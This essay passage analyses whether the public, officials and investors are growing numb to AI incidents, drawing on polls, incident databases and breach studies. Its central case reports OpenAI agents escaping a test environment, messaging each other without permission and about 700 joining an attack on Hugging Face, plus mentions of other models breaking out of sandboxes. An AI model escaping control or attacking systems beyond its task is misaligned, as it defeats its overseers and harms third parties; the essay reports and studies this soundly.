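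The press reacted at once. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) called the disclosure terrifying, and other headlines also described the agents as "rogue". *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quoted cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who rejected that word because the agent had simply cheated at a task it was given. Articles were still appearing on September 1, six weeks after OpenAI's announcement, as new reports and official letters gave journalists more to write about. New announcements had similarly revived tweets about the US personnel office breach. This coverage does not show whether the break-in got more or less attention from the press than a similar incident would have received a few years earlier.

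Other AI companies also responded quickly. By July 24, executives were calling on OpenAI to release more details (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Nvidia's alliance promised to share open security tools, but Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort for open AI models. Companies can react strongly to an incident because it helps them argue for something else they want.

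OpenAI first called the incident "unprecedented". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, called it a "warning shot" and said the company had delayed some training runs and was tightening its safeguards. But Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington in the week after the disclosure, pushing for the speedy rollout of the company's latest model.

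Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from the AI safety organization Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could examine and could remove nonpublic information from their report. METR says that, apart from omissions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

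Critics asked why the investigators had only six days on site and why OpenAI had limited their investigation to the attack on Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The original plan was for two days, and OpenAI invited them back twice. METR stands by its findings but acknowledges that, while drafting and editing, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future.

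### The states and Congress

Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay written that week, reports that the House subcommittee's leaders asked OpenAI for a briefing and that the attorneys general, all Republicans, demanded that it preserve its data. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model, but OpenAI says the model behind most of the attack was for internal research only.

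California went further. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state's Attorney General alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped that environment. Earlier incidents thus became part of the legal case, as Facebook's earlier misconduct did in 2019. California says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI wrote in August that its own monitoring raised the alarm and that it then notified Hugging Face.

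California is seeking court orders that would change how OpenAI operates, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. The total penalty would depend on what the court counts as a violation. The two defendants would owe a combined $400,000 for eighty violations, or $5 billion for a million, perhaps one for each misled user.

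An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The statement concerned AI systems' misbehavior in general rather than the July attack. Still, describing such misbehavior as an industry-wide problem could make it seem more normal than calling the attack unprecedented had.

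State legal action against OpenAI began before the break-in. Florida sued on June 1 over harms it attributes to ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* calls it the first such suit by a state. By November, at least eight states were suing over the chatbot, Boone reports. Officials already pursuing OpenAI may have reacted faster to the break-in than they otherwise would have.

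Reactions from the autumn are harder to attribute. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a rival AI company, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). The letters of August 3 and METR's investigation came before his resignation, so it can't explain them. California's suit came later, but the complaint centers on the break-in. If a poll taken that autumn found more concern about AI, either the break-in or the resignation could be the reason.

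### Users, the wider public and investors

OpenAI said that the incident had not affected its customers' data or its products, so most ChatGPT users had no direct reason to leave. Many probably had not heard of the incident. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservatives and liberals rated messages about AI risk as they listened. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified when they learned of it.

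In late July, the first focus groups heard warnings about catastrophic risk from the heads of AI companies, and conservatives found them unconvincing. In August the researchers replaced those warnings with an account of the break-in, and participants took catastrophic risk more seriously. The script was meant to persuade, and the researchers had changed other parts of it too, so the break-in may not fully explain the difference. Focus groups are also too small and selective to represent the public. But participants were horrified when they first heard about the break-in, which one would not expect of people worn out by years of AI incidents. Lack of awareness is a likelier reason for their earlier silence, as it was for many victims in the browsing study of data breaches.

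Some people who did know about the break-in dismissed it. When Platformer's writer posted on Bluesky about further misbehavior by OpenAI's models, some users replied that the attack was a marketing stunt, that software can't have intentions, or that the model had just imitated science fiction in its training data. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, called OpenAI's disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", according to Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. These objections sound more like distrust or disbelief than habituation, since habituated people would be less likely to argue.

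National surveys don't show a clear effect of the break-in on public opinion. In August 2026, 46 percent of Americans were confident that AI would act in the public interest, almost the same as in late 2024, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. But confidence fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans. The break-in probably didn't cause this reversal, which could have happened at any time between the two surveys.

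Another poll, by Gallup and Bentley University, found that nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 percent the year before. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* links the change to AI's spread through businesses and classrooms. Trust in AI had started to fall before the break-in. It peaked in October 2025, according to Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026*, although people's reported use of AI continued to rise. Use of a product is therefore a poor measure of whether people object to it, as was also true of Facebook.

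Investors' reaction is hard to measure because OpenAI was private and had no daily share price. The shares of a listed company that owned part of OpenAI would be a weak substitute. If the stake made up 5 percent of that company's value, a 10 percent fall in OpenAI's value would lower the listed company's share price by only 0.5 percent, which ordinary price movements over a few days could easily hide.

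### Earlier warnings that drew less attention

Digital Spirits argues that little about the break-in was new and that officials had ignored several earlier warnings. The table lists four of them.

| When | Incident | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Anthropic reports that Chinese state hackers used its Claude model to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several attacks | Front-page coverage and a congressional hearing that also covered other technologies |
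| December 2025 to February 2026 | An attacker uses Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and steals hundreds of millions of records | Little coverage |
| April 2026 | Anthropic reports that a new model got out of its test environment and posted on public web pages | Little notice of a passage deep in a 244-page document |
| July 1, 2026 | The security company Sysdig describes what may be the first ransomware attacker to work entirely through AI | Coverage by a few specialist outlets |

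The reaction grew stronger at the end of this series, whereas habituation would normally weaken it. The Mexican attacks did far more direct damage than the break-in at Hugging Face, so the amount of harm doesn't explain the difference either. But the essay covers these incidents because most had received too little attention, and other serious incidents may have received more.

The essay suggests that the break-in got attention because it made a good story and because AI companies stressed its importance. The November 2025 report weakens the second explanation, since Anthropic publicized it prominently and the sense of urgency was still gone within a month. Novelty may have mattered more. Platformer describes the break-in as the first publicly known case of AI agents planning and successfully carrying out such an attack by themselves. In the Chinese and Mexican cases, people had directed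 the AI.

Congress did not clearly react more strongly than before. The November report led to a hearing, while by early August the break-in had led to a request for a briefing. The states reacted more strongly, and they were already in conflict with OpenAI.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found three cases in which its own models had broken into outside systems, and on August 6 Meta revealed another. Comparing the reactions to these disclosures could show whether people were already getting used to this kind of incident. But Digital Spirits considers Anthropic's cases less serious than OpenAI's, so a weaker reaction to them would not by itself indicate habituation.

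### How many AI incidents there have been

The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm or near-harm involving AI and groups them by event. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that the number of incidents rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. The table shows the number of incidents as an index, with 2022 set to 100.

| Period | Incidents, with 2022 as 100 |
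|---|---|
| 2022 | 100 |
| 2023 | 150 |
| 2024 | 225 |
| January to October 2025 | more than 225 |

There were more incidents in ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024, so the monthly rate had risen by more than 20 percent. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, cautions that the growth partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. He also warns against letting present harms become "part of the background noise".

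His caution matters for judging press fatigue, because an incident that no journalist covers is unlikely to enter the database. If the press lost interest, the count could fall even while harm increased. The rising total suggests that journalists as a group have not lost interest in AI failures, though they may cover each one less. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination did fall in 2025, but the count can't show whether those harms had become rarer or journalists had tired of them.

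Many recorded incidents have little in common with the break-in. Reports of people using AI maliciously, especially for scams and disinformation, have grown eightfold since 2022. Someone used to stories about fake celebrity videos might still pay attention to a story about AI agents attacking a company, because habituation is largely specific to the stimulus.

It is also hard to decide what counts as one incident. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues describe a Dutch scandal in which an algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of benefit fraud. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

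The public also hears about only some incidents. According to California's complaint, as Xinhua reports it, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. The public can't grow used to incidents it never hears about, but employees of these companies might.

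### Which incidents drew a response

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyzed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database as of March 2025. Editors had tagged 163 of the reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses. The tag was meant for official statements by the organizations that had built or used the AI system, but only five of them fitted that definition. Most of the others recorded indirect comments from those organizations or the reactions of victims, campaigners and lawmakers.

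The researchers expected more responses where someone was clearly responsible, but found fewer. The last column below shows the share of incidents with a tagged response, estimated from their published percentages.

| Who built and used the AI system | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with a response | Estimated response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same known organization | 45% | 33% | 4% |
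| Nobody could identify either | 9% | 29% | 15% |
| All other cases | 46% | 38% | 4% |

About 80 percent of the incidents in the middle row involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or voices. In one case, students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates. Parents organized, police investigated, and state and federal lawmakers promoted new legislation. Richards and colleagues think victims' lack of any legal remedy helped drive the reaction. The gap may also be wider because editors began adding the tags only in 2023, when deepfakes were becoming more common.

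The response also seems to depend on who was harmed. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, but it opened a formal inquiry within a month when one of its systems harmed an organization. Richards and colleagues treat this as tentative evidence that organizations get more substantial responses than individual users do. The Hugging Face case fits, since the victim was a well-known company and OpenAI brought in outside investigators within days.

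Repetition sometimes strengthened the criticism. When a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car, a journalist pointed out that it was the third reported crash of its kind and asked why Tesla was allowed to offer the system. By contrast, wrongful arrests and other harms from governments' use of AI drew almost no tagged responses. Richards and colleagues worry that such harms could come to seem normal, but the database doesn't show whether they once drew a stronger reaction.

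The number of reports filed under an incident is not a reliable measure of attention. A single volunteer often submits most of them, and one told the researchers that they stopped searching when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. Reports per incident could therefore fall simply because volunteers had less time.

### What one case can show

The reaction to the break-in is good evidence that officials and journalists could still respond to a severe and unusual AI incident in 2026. It doesn't show that they were as responsive as before. No earlier incident was similar enough to serve as a baseline, so the same break-in might have drawn an even stronger reaction in 2023.

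People could also react strongly to one severe incident while being habituated to minor ones. In the invented example below, coverage of each minor incident falls by more than half.

| Year | Minor incidents | Articles about each | Severe incidents | Articles about each | Average per incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 20 | 0 | none | 20 |
| Later year | 300 | 8 | 1 | 6,000 | 28 |

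A single event raises the average. To detect habituation, researchers would have to compare reactions to equally severe incidents over several years, and separate familiar kinds of incident from new ones.

Incident counts alone can't supply this, as Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, show. The counts combine the true rate of harm with how widely people use AI, how late reports arrive and how much attention the media pay. The researchers divided the course of a type of incident into six phases, as epidemiologists do with outbreaks. For self-driving cars, they compared the phases inferred from the database with those inferred from reports that companies must file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. They measured the match with Cohen's kappa:

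κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that two sources agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. The result was 0.062, which would mean agreement about 53 percent of the time if chance alone produced agreement half the time.

No comparable official record exists for deepfakes. The researchers found one lasting change in deepfake risk, in March 2022, after which their measure stayed above its earlier level for 43 months. They point out that even a reliable warning of this kind has no effect unless some institution can act on it. Public inaction may therefore reflect a lack of such institutions as well as fading concern.

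California's crash reports would be a good place to start testing for habituation, because companies must file them whether or not journalists are interested. Researchers could group the crashes by severity and track the number of news articles per crash over the years. For other incidents, Simon Mylius of MIT FutureTech and colleagues have released a tool that uses a language model to rate the severity of entries in the AI Incident Database, though nobody has fully validated it yet. The European Union's AI Act and a California law also require developers to report some incidents, but only the most serious, so those reports couldn't reveal habituation to minor ones.

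Event studies could test investors' reactions in the same way. Researchers could include Meta's August 6 disclosure because Meta is publicly traded, but they would need many AI incidents at listed companies, each rated for severity and classed as a first or repeat incident. Even then, share prices might fall less after repeat incidents because investors had already priced in the risk, rather than because they had become habituated.

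## Which mechanisms carry over to AI incidents

Nobody has run those tests on AI incidents, so forecasts of how people will react to them depend on why people reacted to breaches the way they did. Each explanation applies only under certain conditions. If those conditions also hold for AI incidents, people may react weakly without having become habituated.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who reacted | How much | For how long | Less than before? | Mechanism tested |
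|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breached companies' shares | Investors | Average losses of 0.2 to 0.7 percent in several samples | Usually days | Probably, after a company's later breaches; no clear trend over the years | Repricing, though not separately from habituation |
| Home Depot, 2014 | Debit card customers | No detectable difference between stores with and without a Lowe's nearby | Nothing to fade | Not tested | Missing alternatives |
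| US personnel office, 2015 | Twitter users | About 330 tweets a day | Two months, with sharp drops after each news event | Not tested | None |
| Equifax, 2017 | Victims | Share with a credit freeze rose from 0.7 to 2.8 percent | More than a year | No; slightly more at first in states hit by an earlier breach | Effect of an earlier breach, roughly |
| Facebook, 2018 | Victims | Trust fell by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, relative to other users | Less than six months | No detectable difference, in a small sample | Lock-in and earlier breaches |
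| US hospitals, 2007 to 2013 | Patients | No detectable loss after a new breach, implausibly large losses after earlier ones | Up to three years | Possibly more | Missing alternatives |
| SK Telecom and KT, 2025 to 2026 | Mobile customers | 166,441 and about 270,000 left while exit fees were waived | Weeks | No, but discounts encouraged people to switch | Cost of leaving, roughly |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Officials, journalists, AI companies | Official letters, an outside investigation and a lawsuit | At least four months | No, but no earlier incident was similar enough | None |

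Only the share price studies suggest that people reacted less to a later breach than to an earlier one. Several of the other reactions were small or brief from the start, which suggests mechanisms that don't depend on repeated breaches.

### Resignation

Resigned people want control but don't expect to get it, like the Equifax victims who gave up on protecting themselves. Many Americans seem to feel this way about AI. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 57 percent felt they had little or no control over whether AI plays a part in their lives, and 13 percent felt they had a lot. Sixty-one percent wanted more control, up from 55 percent in 2024.

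These percentages don't show how many people gave both answers. The overlap could be anywhere from 18 percent of adults (57 + 61 − 100) to 57 percent. Even people who gave both answers may not be resigned, because people with little control may still expect to gain more control.

The results for healthcare are similar. Fierce Healthcare's *53% of US adults feel they have no say* describes a Pew survey from June 2026 in which 63 percent wanted more say over the use of AI in their care. But 46 percent didn't know whether their care had involved AI, and people can't object to uses of AI they don't know about.

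Interviews with phone users in *From Neglect to Resignation* (2026) suggest how resignation develops. When users noticed how much AI could infer about them, most first tried to adjust, for example by leaving out private details. Over time, more of them decided that such steps made little difference. One user thought data leaks were unavoidable for anyone who used digital devices.

Some people are resigned about AI because they had already given up on privacy. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) quotes a user who reasoned that phones harvest everyone's data anyway, "so who cares". Years of data breaches could therefore weaken people's response to even the first AI incident they hear about. The study doesn't show how common this attitude is.

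People who have given up on protecting themselves may still want the government to act. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans think the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if these slowed development.

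*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll in which 58 percent of respondents said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. This is good evidence that people aren't indifferent, but they could still be resigned, because the imaginary button gives them the power that resigned people believe they lack.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. People could therefore become resigned about politics as well as personal precautions, although support for new rules is strong.

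### Perceived inevitability

Customers who think breaches are unavoidable have little reason to leave one company for another. OpenAI's description of AI misbehavior as an industry-wide challenge could similarly give customers less reason to switch AI providers.

The belief that AI itself is inevitable is different, because someone can hold it and still demand strict testing, just as someone who expects cars to remain common can support speed limits.

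*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and found that industry representatives described future development as unstoppable. Senator Richard Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be a couple of years away, but argued that attempts to pause or curb AI were unfeasible. The study concludes that this belief kept him from considering laws to slow development.

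The belief that AI development can't be slowed could weaken the response to AI incidents more among officials than among customers. Facebook and Equifax paid penalties because regulators and courts imposed them, not because customers left. Legislators who hold this belief may respond to a serious incident only with rules that leave the pace of development unchanged.

The public seems less willing to accept the current pace. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers a poll in which people also had little confidence in either political party to manage AI. Quinnipiac found that 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

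CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans want to slow AI but not stop it, which seems to contradict the finding that 58 percent would push a button to stop it. The wording probably explains much of the difference, because the button question doesn't offer a moderate answer. These questions also measure what people want rather than what they think is possible.

### Changing chatbots and avoiding AI

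Facebook's users stayed to keep in touch with friends, and exit fees kept some of SK Telecom's customers from leaving. Most people who want to change chatbots face neither obstacle.

Many chatbot users already use more than one. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey of 5,119 American adults, 49 percent used chatbots. ChatGPT had the most users, at 44 percent of adults, followed by Gemini at 24 percent and Copilot at 17 percent. The figures for all seven chatbots surveyed add up to 116 percent of adults, so the average chatbot user used about 2.4 of them (116 / 49).

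Customers can also organize. Euronews (2026) reports that a proposed boycott of ChatGPT called QuitGPT surged in popularity after OpenAI signed a military deal in February 2026. The boycott responded to a business decision rather than an AI incident, and its popularity doesn't show how many people stopped using ChatGPT.

People who use chatbots for companionship may find it harder to leave. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) interviewed users of AI companions and found that those who recognized harms kept using the companions. Some limited their use to manage the risks, while others accepted the risks to their data because the relationship mattered to them. A competing product may not replace a companion that someone has talked to for months. But only 4 percent of adults in Gottfried and colleagues' survey used chatbots for companionship, so this kind of lock-in affects few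 people so far.

Avoiding AI altogether is much harder than switching chatbots. More American adults read the AI summaries above their search results (60 percent) than use chatbots, and another 10 percent aren't sure whether they read them. In a June 2026 King's College London survey of 2,055 British adults, 70 percent thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI.

Opting out of a single use of AI can be difficult too. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media posts about AI harms, quotes someone who did not want their messages on a platform used to train AI. The company asked for screenshots proving that its AI models had the person's information.

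But 42 percent of the British adults deliberately limited how much AI they used. This is a partial precaution, like paying cash for food deliveries after the breach in India, and a count of active users would miss most of it. Privacy and security were among the main reasons, though the survey didn't link the precaution to any incident.

Workers have less freedom than consumers, though estimates of how much less vary widely:

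- Only 6 percent of 2,078 US workers were required to use AI, according to Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026*.
- In a survey of 1,047 full-time professionals by the hiring platform Howdy, 51 percent faced an official expectation to use AI and 24 percent an unofficial one, Macao News reports.
- About 26 percent of 918 employed American adults had avoided or refused AI without telling their manager or team, according to Omni Calculator.
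- A survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries found that 54 percent had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous 30 days and done the work by hand, Fortune (2026) reports.

An expectation is weaker than a requirement, and Howdy's respondents may work in jobs where AI is especially common. Founder Reports found that 89 percent of workers had used AI for work, while Gottfried and colleagues found that 38 percent used chatbots for work. The questions differ, but such a large gap suggests some of the company surveys attracted people who already used AI.

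A worker who objects to an AI company after an incident usually can't cancel their employer's contract with it. Many workers can evidently skip AI for some tasks, but doing so quietly puts little pressure on the company, because the employer keeps paying for the tools.

A lack of alternatives held back some breach victims. It should matter little when people are angry at one chatbot's maker, but much more when they are angry at AI in general.

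### Harm that is spread thinly

Most breach victims lost little, and those who suffered identity theft often couldn't tell which breach had caused it. So each person had little reason to act, even if the total harm was large. Some AI incidents are similar. The Hugging Face break-in did no direct harm to most people, and someone whose posts were used without permission to train a model may never notice a loss.

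Other AI failures do serious harm to a smaller number of people. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) describes a woman with cerebral palsy in Arkansas whose home care fell from 56 to 32 hours a week after the state began using an algorithm. In Michigan, an automated system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud and seized millions of dollars from their wages and tax refunds.

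These victims have strong reasons to complain, but the rest of the public has little contact with them. The Equifax breach gave nearly half the country a small reason to worry, whereas a faulty benefits system gives a few people a large one. Lawsuits and campaigns are more likely after a benefits failure, but neither kind of incident is likely to change consumer behavior broadly.

The condition could stop holding as AI incidents become more serious. An AI system that shut down a region's hospitals would harm many people at once in a way they could hardly miss.

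### Habituation to similar news

Habituation requires stimuli that are frequent and similar. Breach headlines may have been both, but breach letters were not. AI incidents are often in the news, but they range from fake videos to wrongful fraud accusations to agents that break into other companies' computers. That variety should slow habituation, except to the most familiar kinds of incident.

Polls on attitudes to AI give only indirect evidence. The table combines Pew's figures up to 2025 with the latest figure from *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026).

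| Year | More concerned than excited about AI | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% |

Concern about AI jumped in 2023 and has hardly changed since, even though recorded AI incidents kept rising. This doesn't rule out habituation, since people can stay concerned while doing less, as the students in the phone experiment did. Views about AI also depend on jobs, schools and people's own experience, so steady concern can't show how people reacted to incidents.

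Other polls show larger changes. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that the share of voters worried by AI fell over three years to about four in ten. According to Semafor, Bentley University and Gallup also found attitudes improving for two years before turning more negative in 2026. Gallup reports that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 percent over the last year but was still higher than in 2023 and 2024.

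Habituation could explain the earlier improvement, but so could familiarity with useful products, since the people who used AI most were also the most optimistic. The decline in 2026 is harder to explain by habituation, unless the latest incidents seemed new enough to bring back the reaction.

Americans also show little sign of being tired of hearing about AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, 36 percent thought people had made AI out to be a smaller deal than it really is, and only 21 percent thought they had made it out to be a bigger one. People tired of AI news would probably have chosen the second answer more often than the first.

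### When the product itself misbehaves

A breached company is often the victim of a crime, so although it may have been careless, its customers can also blame the thieves. When an AI agent breaks into another company's systems on its own, there is no outside criminal to blame, and the obvious target is the company that built the agent.

This difference disappears when people misuse AI. The attacker who used Claude and ChatGPT against Mexican government agencies was a criminal, and the AI companies' position was closer to that of a breached retailer. Quinnipiac found that 52 percent of people were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents.

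Customers may also blame a company less when its AI made the mistake. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, cited by Longoni and colleagues, found that people responded less negatively to a brand's harmful error if an algorithm had caused it than if a person had. People held the algorithm less responsible, and some of that leniency extended to the brand. Bigman and colleagues similarly found less moral outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than by a person.

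These studies compared an algorithm with an employee, but comparing AI incidents with breaches means comparing a faulty product with an outside thief. People might blame a company less for its AI than for its staff, but still more than for a hacker. Nobody seems to have tested all three together.

### One failure counted against all AI

Longoni and colleagues found that people generalize more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's, an effect they call "algorithmic transference". Across 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, people typically read about an algorithm or a person who had made serious mistakes, such as miscalculating benefits in one state. They then rated how likely a different algorithm or person, usually in another state, was to make mistakes, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

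| Experiment | Another algorithm | Another person | Other condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationally representative sample | 4.81 | 4.30 | |
| People trained or working in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 | |
| Participants told that the algorithms or people differed widely | 4.64 | 4.45 | |
| Comparison with brands | 5.14 | 4.46 | Another brand: 4.21 |
| Human oversight | 5.39 | 4.60 | Another algorithm overseen by a person: 4.30 |

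This is probably because people think algorithms are more alike than people are. In one experiment, participants rated the similarity of algorithms at 5.60 out of 7 and that of people at 4.46. When the researchers described the algorithms as very different from each other, most of the gap in expected mistakes disappeared. Knowing more about AI made no detectable difference.

Everyone in these comparisons had read about a failure, and the researchers did not measure expectations beforehand, so some of the gap could reflect an existing belief that algorithms make more mistakes. Longoni and colleagues partly addressed this in two experiments by telling everyone how often benefit calculations are wrong, and the gap remained. The disappearing gap also supports their explanation. Still, the scores measure how much people expected another algorithm to fail, not how much a single news story had changed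 their minds.

Breaches can also harm companies that weren't breached. *Spillover effects of data breach on consumer perceptions* (Park, Shin and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with imaginary online retailers, in which one retailer's breach made people think their data was less safe with a competitor and made them less willing to shop there. This may help explain why Home Depot's customers didn't move to Lowe's, if the breach made both stores seem risky.

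Longoni and colleagues' brand comparison doesn't contradict this. Participants were no more likely to expect a failure from another brand than from another person, but every participant had read about a failure, so the experiment can't show whether the story harmed the second brand too. The two studies also used different scales, so they can't show whether spillover is larger for AI than for breaches.

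Park and colleagues found that a competitor could avoid the spillover with a message about its cybersecurity, and even gain from it. Describing algorithms as different from each other had a similar effect in Longoni and colleagues' experiment. An AI company could likewise respond to a rival's incident by explaining how its own safeguards differ. But Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins by their own models after OpenAI's, which made it harder to believe that only one company had the problem, so generalizing from one company's AI to another's can be reasonable.

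If people generalize this way, AI incidents could drive fewer customers away from the company responsible and create more distrust of the whole industry. A customer who thinks all AI is equally unreliable has little reason to switch chatbots, but may have more reason to support regulation. The experiments tested single failures, mostly by government algorithms, so it remains unclear whether distrust would keep growing after repeated failures.

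### Duties to report incidents

Breach laws require companies to write to the people affected, while the main laws on AI incidents require reports to governments instead. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

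The narrow definition includes loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured, but it includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer even if no one is hurt. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, major harm to property or the environment, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Neither law requires a letter to each person affected, though breach laws still apply if an AI incident exposes personal data.

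People therefore can't grow tired of AI incident letters as they supposedly did of breach letters. They are more likely never to hear of an incident. Officials will see more incidents than the public will, so any habituation to reports might show up among them first. Kesari's findings on breach laws suggest that reporting to regulators could still work well.

### Why a mild record is less reassuring for AI

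Investors reasonably repriced breaches because they had seen many and knew roughly what these had cost. Suppose that 100 breaches lowered share prices by 0.3 percent on average, with a standard error of 0.26 points. That result would be about 37 times as likely if the true average were 0.3 percent as it would be if the true average were 1 percent. This likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence favors one theory over the other.

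The same reasoning works badly for AI if incidents become more severe as AI systems become more capable. The illustrative numbers below give the chance of at least one severe incident each year under two hypotheses, one in which the chance stays constant and one in which it doubles every year as AI becomes more capable.

| Year | Constant risk | Risk that rises with capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.25% |
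| 2 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 1% | 2% |
| 5 | 1% | 4% |
| 6 | 1% | 8% |
| 7 | 1% | 16% |
| 8 | 1% | 32% |

Suppose five years pass with only mild incidents. The probability of this is 0.951 if the risk is constant and 0.924 if it rises, so the likelihood ratio is

0.951 / 0.924 ≈ 1.03

The mild record barely helps to distinguish between the two hypotheses. Someone who considered them equally likely at the start should now put the probability of constant risk at 50.7 percent. But the chance of a severe incident over the next three years is about 3 percent if the risk is constant and 47 percent if it rises, so that person should put the overall chance at about 25 percent, despite the five quiet years.

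Five years without a severe incident should be more reassuring to a person who expected such incidents to have begun by then than to one who expected them later. If the second hypothesis had put the chance of a severe incident at 30 percent in each of years 3 to 5, the likelihood ratio would be nearly 3, and the five quiet years would be moderate evidence against it.

Breaches could also become more severe, and investors who assume they won't may be wrong. But a breach's cost to a company depends mainly on the data it holds and on what courts and customers do, none of which changes automatically as computers improve. AI incidents depend directly on what AI systems can do. Counting only the damage from the Hugging Face break-in would miss what it showed about the agents' abilities.

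A calm market would also be weak evidence of how much danger the public faces because, as with breaches, most of the harm could fall on people who own no shares in the company.

### Whether the public is already numb

*The Hindenburg of AI Crashes Every Day, and Nobody Cares*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, argues that the public already ignores AI disasters. It responds to Michael Wooldridge, an AI professor at Oxford, who warned that a disaster could shatter confidence in AI as the Hindenburg's crash did for airships. The post argues that such disasters are already happening, including fatal car crashes and wrongly denied insurance claims. It suggests that people ignore them because each case is separate and companies settle it quietly, whereas 36 people died on camera in the Hindenburg disaster.

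That argument describes scattered harm and poor visibility more than habituation. If people have never seen the incidents as a group, they haven't had the chance to get used to them. More publicity might then produce a strong reaction, like that of the focus group participants who were horrified to learn of the July break-in.

The technology writer Om Malik argued in April 2026 that people forgive human error but treat machine error "as if it were heresy". He cites research on a "perfection scheme", in which people expect machines to work without fault and so are more disappointed when they fail. Another study he describes found that customers were angrier at self-service machines that made mistakes than at employees who did. Empathy reduced their anger at employees but not at machines.

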